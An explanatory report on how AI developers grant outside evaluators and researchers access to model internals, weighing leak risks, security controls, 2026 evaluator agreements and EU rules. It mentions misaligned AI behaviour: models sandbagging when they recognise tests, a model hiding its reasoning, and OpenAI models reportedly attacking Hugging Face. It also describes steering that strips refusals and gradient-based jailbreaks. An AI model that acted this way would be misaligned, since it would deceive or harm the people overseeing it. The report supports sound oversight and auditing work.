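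| Access persistence | Accounts that expire automatically | Checklists for ending access | Expiry clauses |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones, and no control is the evaluator's responsibility alone.

The list has no row for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks. A developer that wanted to let outsiders steer its model would have to devise many of the controls itself. The list draws on expert advice and on research that mostly concerns protecting closed models and their weights. Hurel and colleagues don't measure how well any of the controls work.

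### What each control can stop

Identity checks can keep out applicants with a suspicious record, but they also turn away honest people. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants is hostile, and a check catches 80% of hostile applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones. Screening 1,000 applicants would then have an 80% chance of stopping the hostile one and would reject about 50 honest researchers.

Confidentiality agreements give the developer grounds to sue or end the collaboration after a leak. They deter people with a reputation to lose and make clear to careless researchers what they mustn't publish, but they do little to deter a spy and can't stop a thief with a stolen password. The developer can enforce them only if it notices the leak, and a rival that learned a trade secret would have no reason to disclose that it had.

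OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything testers create by using them. Another ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but those covering trade secrets last as long as the information remains a trade secret.

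**Company laptops and supervised rooms** make it harder to copy data. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, OpenAI let one researcher each from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, test its system for monitoring AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. A researcher working this way can't leave activations in an unsecured folder at home or lose a laptop while travelling.

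On-site work protects ideas less well. The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, so they could have learned much more about how OpenAI works than someone who sends sentences to a server and receives a probe's classifications.

**Expiring accounts** shorten the period in which a thief can use a stolen login. In the earlier example, 50 accounts each had a 1% chance of being lost within a year, which gave a 39% chance of losing at least one. If the accounts lasted only six weeks, the chance would be

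1 − 0.99^(50 × 6/52) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. But expiry doesn't recover data that someone has already copied, and a thief who acts within hours won't be affected by it.

Even a specialist evaluator can have an access key stolen. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers did not access any sensitive information.

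**Disclosure rules** require researchers to tell the developer about a weakness before publishing it. This gives the developer time to block a jailbreak, but helps less with weaknesses that developers don't yet know how to fix, such as refusals that steering can remove. RUSI's list sets a deadline for evaluators to report dangerous abilities, but none for the developer to respond.

### Anthropic's three tiers

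On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

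Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly challenge.
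- Evaluators in the top tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is the only one so far.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

The news reports don't mention activations, gradients or steering. What METR can see may depend on the rule about architecture, which the reports describe differently. Reuters says the architecture is off limits, while an earlier, shorter story on CNA says Anthropic can redact "certain model architecture details" from what METR publishes. If METR may not see the architecture at all, giving it raw activations would break the rule, because they reveal the model's width. If the rule covers only publication, METR could read raw activations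 and keep the width secret.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, but not activations, gradients or steering.

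The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms for each assessor. The table combines them with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Activations, gradients and steering | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess models, safety practices and risk management | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, for six people | Not stated | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
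| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Not stated | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited than METR's | Not stated | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Not stated | Two reports, with possible redactions |
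| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, plus training and monitoring records | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, for six weeks | Not stated | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will analyse "model internals", with no further detail | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

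Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use the company's own platform to analyse OpenAI's models. This almost certainly involves reading activations. They might also need to change activations to find out what causes a behaviour, but the published terms don't specify whether they can steer models, compute gradients or take data off OpenAI's systems.

The assessor with the clearest access to internals is therefore the least like an independent auditor. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

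Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the new terms fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

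Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule reduces the chance that an employee reveals a trade secret, but it also makes it harder for an employee to report a problem in private.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company. It said that it expected to deepen the relationships and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

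### Secrets, rivals and the right to publish

Before these announcements, Reuters reported that both companies feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. According to one unnamed person familiar with the talks, the companies were discussing having their employees observe the evaluators at work and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

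Observation might help a developer notice someone copying documents, but it could also discourage frank conversations with staff. The exclusivity rule prevents someone from working on two companies' secrets at the same time, but not from moving to a competitor afterwards. It is also expensive for evaluators, who under it would need 30 people to place six at each of five developers.

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies don't seem to have applied such a rule to whole organisations. They may still apply it to individuals.

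Publication was another point of dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said both companies were nevertheless seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

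Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports and that it normally redacted confidential information. That differs from the 2025 contract excerpt, which required written approval before any publication.

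Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

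### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees from its safety department. The newsletter Understanding AI collected their accounts:

- Tomek Korbak, who coordinated with METR, wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI put nothing in writing.
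- Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Jasmine Wang wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

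OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they published an open letter disputing this, the company accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

The three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor what the models were doing. Korbak believes this is why OpenAI dismissed him. They denied rumours that they had leaked to The Information, which had reported that a new model could hide its thinking.

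Outsiders have little to go on beyond each side's account. If OpenAI is right, its vetted and contracted staff mishandled sensitive information, so vetting and contracts can't guarantee that outside researchers will handle it properly. If the three are right, OpenAI used its secrecy rules against people whose work involved talking to evaluators. Either way, the remaining employees have a reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

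Wang also describes an ordinary case of someone inside a company keeping access for too long. She says she asked for an account she no longer needed to be closed, but nobody acted on the request. Automatic expiry would have prevented this.

### What the controls cost in independence

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access have a reason not to upset it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. According to Reuters, their visits grew from a planned two days to six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

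That admission is stronger evidence of a drawback than general complaints about conflicts of interest, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. It doesn't show that they left out anything important.

Developers also choose their evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The company under review can therefore use a security check to exclude a critic. An outside body could do the vetting instead, but someone would have to set it up and give it authority.

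OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors, though it says payment never depends on the results and some decline it.

Some restrictions protect secrets with little effect on evaluators' independence. For example, redacting a layer's width from a report can leave its conclusions unchanged, and evaluators keep more independence if they can tell readers about the redaction. In the July test of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether anything important is missing.

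A developer's right to approve the whole report is harder to justify on security grounds. Anthropic lets METR publish without that approval while protecting architecture and customer data. New evaluators may not recognise which details are sensitive, but a developer could check their drafts for those details without having the power to block an unwelcome conclusion.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

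### Could academics meet these terms?

The outside evaluators in these arrangements are all organisations, and some have considerable resources. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A professor with three doctoral students couldn't easily spend four months inside a company or hire a security team.

The developer is responsible for RUSI's technical controls, and a hosted service could supply expiring accounts, logs and strong login protection to any approved user. Researchers would still have to pass identity checks, complete security training, protect their logins and report any breach. A university group could probably manage this, particularly if the service ran the group's code and returned only results, so that the group had no activations to store.

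The contractual terms could be harder for academics to accept. Doctoral students need to publish, so they could lose years of work if a developer uses its right to block a paper. Non-compete clauses could limit which jobs they can take afterwards. RUSI also recommends a mandatory security assessment before an evaluator gets access, which a small group might fail or be unable to afford.

The terms could be lighter for research on released models. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts exempts non-commercial academic publications from confidentiality duties when the results come from a publicly available version. Another, from its agreements on testing models before release, still requires approval. Neither excerpt mentions activations or gradients, and a developer might treat these as secret even for a released model.

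OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets cybersecurity researchers without requiring them to work inside the company. It checks their identity and trustworthiness, then gives them more permissive versions of OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the programme covers only cybersecurity. A similar one for interpretability would need rules about internal data, but academics could apply without joining an evaluation firm.

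The lack of a shared standard adds to the burden. Hurel and colleagues describe access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent, so a team that wanted to test whether Claude, GPT and Gemini all have a refusal direction like the one in open-weight models might have to pass three assessments and negotiate three contracts. An exclusivity rule could rule out the project altogether, because the team would need access to competitors' models, probably at the same time.

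## Do these risks justify refusing vetted interpretability researchers?

The agreements of 2026 cover a handful of evaluation organisations, so developers still have to decide what to tell a university group that asks to study the activations of Claude or GPT. The argument for refusing is roughly this:

1. Access to a model's internals gives a researcher, or a thief with the researcher's login, a capacity for harm that they wouldn't otherwise have.
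2. Safeguards can't reduce that harm enough.
3. Researchers can do the work on open-weight models, or the developer's employees can do it.
4. The developer should therefore refuse.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which is that the harm avoided outweighs the research lost. A developer that accepted no risk at all couldn't sell its model to the public either. Refusal makes sense when

chance that the access causes harm × cost of that harm > value of the research that nobody could do otherwise

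Suppose one researcher in 1,000 would cause a leak that costs $50 million. The expected cost is $50,000 per researcher, which a good project might justify. If the researcher leaked a model's weights instead, and that cost $10 billion, the expected cost would be $10 million per researcher, which few projects would justify. But if the developer kept the weights on its own servers and cut the chance of theft to one in 10 million per researcher, the expected cost would fall to $1,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the limits on a service can matter as much as the character of its users.

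### Does internal access add a real capacity for harm?

The risks clearly justify refusing vetted researchers some kinds of access. Steering removes most refusals in the open-weight models researchers have tested, and activations from a customer's conversation can reveal what the customer wrote. But nobody has recovered a frontier model's weights from activations, and hidden states have improved the copying of models only modestly. In the closest comparison of jailbreaks with and without gradients, the attack without gradients did slightly better.

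In the worst case Charnock and colleagues describe, a malicious evaluator plans a cyberattack using a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator needs only the model's text answers to do this. An interpretability researcher who records activations from the ordinary released model does not get this help with planning an attack.

Supporters of refusal can reply that published attacks show only what academics have tried, and that intelligence agencies don't publish theirs. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) also say in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that nobody understands the effects of different kinds of access well. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with small quotas, but it also applies to the access companies sell to the public. When researchers showed in 2024 that customers could extract part of OpenAI's and Google's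 models, the companies changed what their APIs returned and went on selling access.

### Can safeguards reduce the risk enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that hosted access, on-site work and legal duties could reduce the risk of leaks to about the risk that employees already pose. Employees might be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear sites, and that financial auditors routinely handle companies' secrets.

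These precedents are encouraging but incomplete. Nuclear inspectors work under treaties, and a regulator can punish an accountant who misuses a client's information. Casper and colleagues concede that, without similar laws, AI companies may not be able to enforce their security rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees. They also don't measure how often auditors or employees leak information.

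The risk added by outside researchers depends on how many get access and how likely each is to leak compared with an employee. If 500 employees can already read a model's activations, adding 25 outsiders who are each as likely to leak as an employee raises the total risk by 5%. If each outsider is five times as risky, perhaps because university computers are easier to hack, the increase is 25%. A developer could reduce the increase by giving outsiders less access than employees, such as only the results of approved experiments.

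Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can "likely" manage the risks with safeguards that other industries already use. They also argue that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That is a weak argument for deep access, because those assessments mostly involved only text. Apart from misuse, they acknowledge that running a secure programme takes staff time. A developer without staff to spare might reasonably ask researchers to wait, but that wouldn't justify a permanent refusal.

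Hurel and colleagues take a similar middle position and recommend that developers not let security concerns impede evaluations critical to safety. Both papers rely on expert judgement more than on tests of the safeguards. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of a May 2026 meeting of about 40 experts, reports that the field still has no shared definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards. Without shared definitions, it is hard to check a claim that a risk is manageable.

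Some of the technology is also not ready. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system for running evaluations inside secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 processors, but only with small models that customers don't use. So developers can't yet rely on enclaves to protect a frontier model during interpretability work, but they can rely on simpler measures, such as keeping the weights on their own servers and limiting how much data leaves them.

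### What internal access finds that outputs miss

Refusing access does more harm if researchers can't learn the same things from a model's answers. Casper and colleagues argue that they can't, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If one prompt in a billion triggers a model's backdoor, a tester who sends a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. So even when such tests find no failures, the model may still have some.

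Testers with internal access can search for bad behaviour by changing a model's activations directly, without first finding the exact prompt that triggers it. Researchers call this a latent-space attack. Gradients can guide this search better than they can guide a search over words. If a small change makes the model behave badly, testers have reason to look for prompts that cause the same behaviour.

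Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. The auditor could compare the model's answers to both groups, but might miss the topics where they differ. If no probe could detect the user's group from the activations, the auditor would have better evidence that the model wasn't tailoring its answers.

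That evidence depends on the choice of probe. Suppose the model uses two hidden units, and conservative users produce activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while liberal users produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations can't separate the groups, but multiplying the two activations gives 1 for every conservative user and −1 for every liberal user. An auditor who tried only the weighted sum would wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the difference.

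A newer reason for internal access is that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A model could then behave well, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026) treats this as a reason to give evaluators deeper access. The reason is strong in principle, because more test prompts don't help if the model recognises them all as tests, whereas its activations might show that it does. However, Apollo carries out evaluations for a living, so it would benefit from deeper access.

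The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the argument for them. Casper and colleagues reviewed many studies, some of them on image-recognition systems, but they did not run the same audit with and without internal access. Their review therefore can't establish how many more problems an auditor with access to activations would find in a frontier language model. They also describe thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem.

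Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They say the higher levels will probably require access to logits, weights or activations, or the ability to modify the model, but that the top two aren't feasible yet. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test how much each kind of access contributes to assurance.

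These papers also share authors. Casper, Bucknall and Trager all contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues. Bucknall also worked on Casper's paper, and Casper on Charnock's. Several other contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo. The papers' agreement therefore carries less weight than it would if the groups had reached it separately.

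Some safety tests don't need access to a model's internals. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asked for a helpful-only model, the ability to switch safeguards off, and fine-tuning. A developer can provide all of these through a service without exposing activations. Internals matter most for finding out why a model behaves as it does, or whether it is hiding something.

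### Can open models or employees replace outside researchers?

Open-weight models are good enough for developing methods, but studying them can't explain the behaviour of a particular closed model. This limitation hardly affected interpretability research in 2023. Bucknall and Trager found that most interpretability work used small toy models, and one researcher they interviewed said that no technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. The core features of the research API they recommended included logits, fine-tuning and stable model versions, but not activations or steering.

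That finding is now out of date. Researchers have since steered models with 70 billion weights. OpenAI uses classifiers that read activations to catch cyber misuse, and has hired Goodfire to analyse its models' internals. A developer that relies on these methods can't also claim that they are too immature for outsiders to use.

Employees can do this research. Of the 37 safety papers by company researchers that Bucknall and Trager reviewed in 2023, 26 used only models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of the 18 academic papers.

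But employees are less able to check their employer's claims. If OpenAI reports that its activation classifiers catch most misuse, outsiders can try to get past the classifiers but can't find out why one failed. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework", which they say has a poor record in other industries.

Outside researchers aren't fully independent either, as METR and Redwood admitted after the Hugging Face attack. Giving access to more groups would still help, because the developer couldn't easily silence them all.

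Access also affects which questions researchers study. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all mainly at universities, said that a lack of suitable models could decide whether a project went ahead. One gave the example of studying how models keep track of made-up names for things, which ChatGPT did easily and the open models of the time did badly. Open models have since improved so much that this example is probably obsolete, but the same difficulty arises whenever a closed model gains an ability before open models do.

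### Fear of competitors

Developers often give commercial and safety reasons for secrecy together. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Bucknall and Trager quote, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" when it withheld the model's size and training method. The two reasons need separate answers because the risks would harm different people. OpenAI may lose customers if a rival learns how wide GPT's layers are, whereas patients may die if a criminal gets help attacking a hospital.

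Developers have a legitimate interest in commercial secrecy, but it usually justifies confidentiality rather than refusing access. The access service can hide details such as the model's width, or the developer can require researchers to keep them secret.

Bucknall and Trager suggest that a commercial leak could become a safety problem if it revealed the size of a leading model, because this could encourage other companies to build equally large ones and so spread dangerous abilities. That is plausible, but developers create a similar incentive whenever they announce a new model's test scores.

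Developers have also used claims about the quality of audits to argue against access. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, according to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated. Even if the claim is right about source code, it hardly applies to activations, because a language model's source code doesn't contain what the model learned in training.

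The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, doesn't argue for a blanket refusal. Its *Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that the depth of an assessment depend on the model, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. But it lets the developer choose the depth, and the developer has a commercial reason to choose a shallow assessment.

Two proposals would limit that conflict of interest. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research decide on each application. Brundage and colleagues recommend that independent mediators settle disputes over access, and that auditors treat an unexplained refusal as a mark against the company, as financial auditors do. An academic whose application fails can publicise the refusal but has no comparable recourse.

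### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model, start on August 2, 2026. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

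Developers who sign the code must have independent outside evaluators assess their models for large-scale risks, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. They must give these evaluators adequate access, and the code's examples include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

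The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows a developer to skip the outside evaluation if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed. The second exception requires, among other things, that the new model score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, so a company's strongest new model would rarely qualify for it.

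It is less clear that evaluators must always get activations or gradients. The institute's summary lists both as examples of adequate access, but Charnock and colleagues note that the code also calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match raw activations and gradients to the "more innovative" standard and consider text-only access potentially suitable for a minor update. On their reading, a developer could often comply without showing evaluators any internals.

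The code could cover an academic, but only one working as an evaluator. It defines "independent external" as "a natural or legal person" who doesn't depend on the developer financially or otherwise, so an individual professor could qualify, though one whose laboratory is funded by the developer might not. The institute's summary adds that an evaluator's expertise may be academic.

The work also has to assess one of the risks the code covers, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. A study of whether Claude hides its intentions could count, because the code lists deception as a possible cause of loss of control, but a study of how Claude represents grammar would not. The duty is to arrange an evaluation, so not every qualified researcher who applies is entitled to access.

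Charnock and colleagues report that, under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Even 20 days would be short for an interpretability project that starts by training new probes.

The code's definitions cover concerns on both sides of the argument. They list a lack of explainability and a model's vulnerability to theft as possible sources of large-scale risk. They also list hostile insiders and accidental leaks as threats, so a developer that lets researchers in still has to guard against both.

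Other policy documents mention researchers without giving them a right to access. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's NTIA, recognised that both researchers and auditors need appropriate access, and that rigorous work could require access to components of the model itself. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, outside evaluators and cybersecurity researchers. Academic interpretability researchers don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

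### What a developer could reasonably grant

These risks justify refusing some kinds of access, but not refusing every vetted researcher. The table lists terms that a reasonable developer could offer, based on the evidence so far.

| Kind of access | Who could have it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Features or probe results on the researcher's own prompts | Anyone with a confirmed identity and a research plan, including students | Released models only, with a daily quota and no confidential system prompt |
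| Raw activations at many layers | University groups and non-profits that pass a basic security check | Widely spaced layers, a limit on total data, no customers' text or hidden reasoning |
| Gradients | The same groups, for a stated experiment | Gradients from the main model but not from its separate classifiers |
| Steering | The same groups | Output filters stay on, and the model has no tools or internet access |
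| Internals of a model with restricted abilities | A few specialist evaluators, on site or in a locked-down service | Full answers only if the work requires them |

**Features and probe results** let a researcher do little that a customer can't, since the researcher already knows the prompt and can buy the model's answer. Refusing a vetted researcher this access would be hard to justify. That would change if someone showed that labelled features made copying a model much cheaper or revealed reasoning the developer withholds. The developer could then return fewer features for each token, or only a probe's final classification.

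Raw activations reveal trade secrets such as the model's width, and researchers can save them in bulk. The developer therefore needs a confidentiality agreement and a limit on how much data researchers can save, but a small group could meet both conditions. If anyone recovered a large share of a transformer's weights from widely spaced activation readings, the developer should stop sending out activations and run researchers' code on its own servers. A developer that has already published the model's architecture could relax the rules because it has fewer secrets to protect.

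The server can often keep the gradients and return only the size of each effect, which is much less useful to someone searching for jailbreaks. The developer should be more careful with models that accept images, because gradient-based attacks work better on pixels than on words. It could offer gradients for text but not for images. Stricter limits on text gradients would also be justified if testing showed that they cut the time needed to jailbreak the public service from hours to minutes.

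The evidence of danger is strongest for steering, but the danger comes mainly from the answers a steered model writes, and many experiments need only measurements. The developer could let a few researchers whose projects depend on unfiltered answers read them on its premises. Evidence that steered models could write harmful answers that get past the output filters would be a reason to return only measurements. The developer would have reason to relax the rules if tests showed that a frontier model still refuses harmful requests when steered.

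**Models with restricted abilities** are the strongest case for refusal, because their text answers alone could help an attacker. Most interpretability researchers don't need these models and could use the version sold to the public. If a researcher needs to study the restricted model itself, the developer could let them record activations while the model reads approved, harmless sentences and generates no text. Evaluators who measure hacking or biological abilities need full answers, so the developer should give that access only to organisations with strong security, such as government institutes. Any refusal should end once an open model has the same ability.

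Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, so a developer might have to turn away a trustworthy academic because of their nationality.
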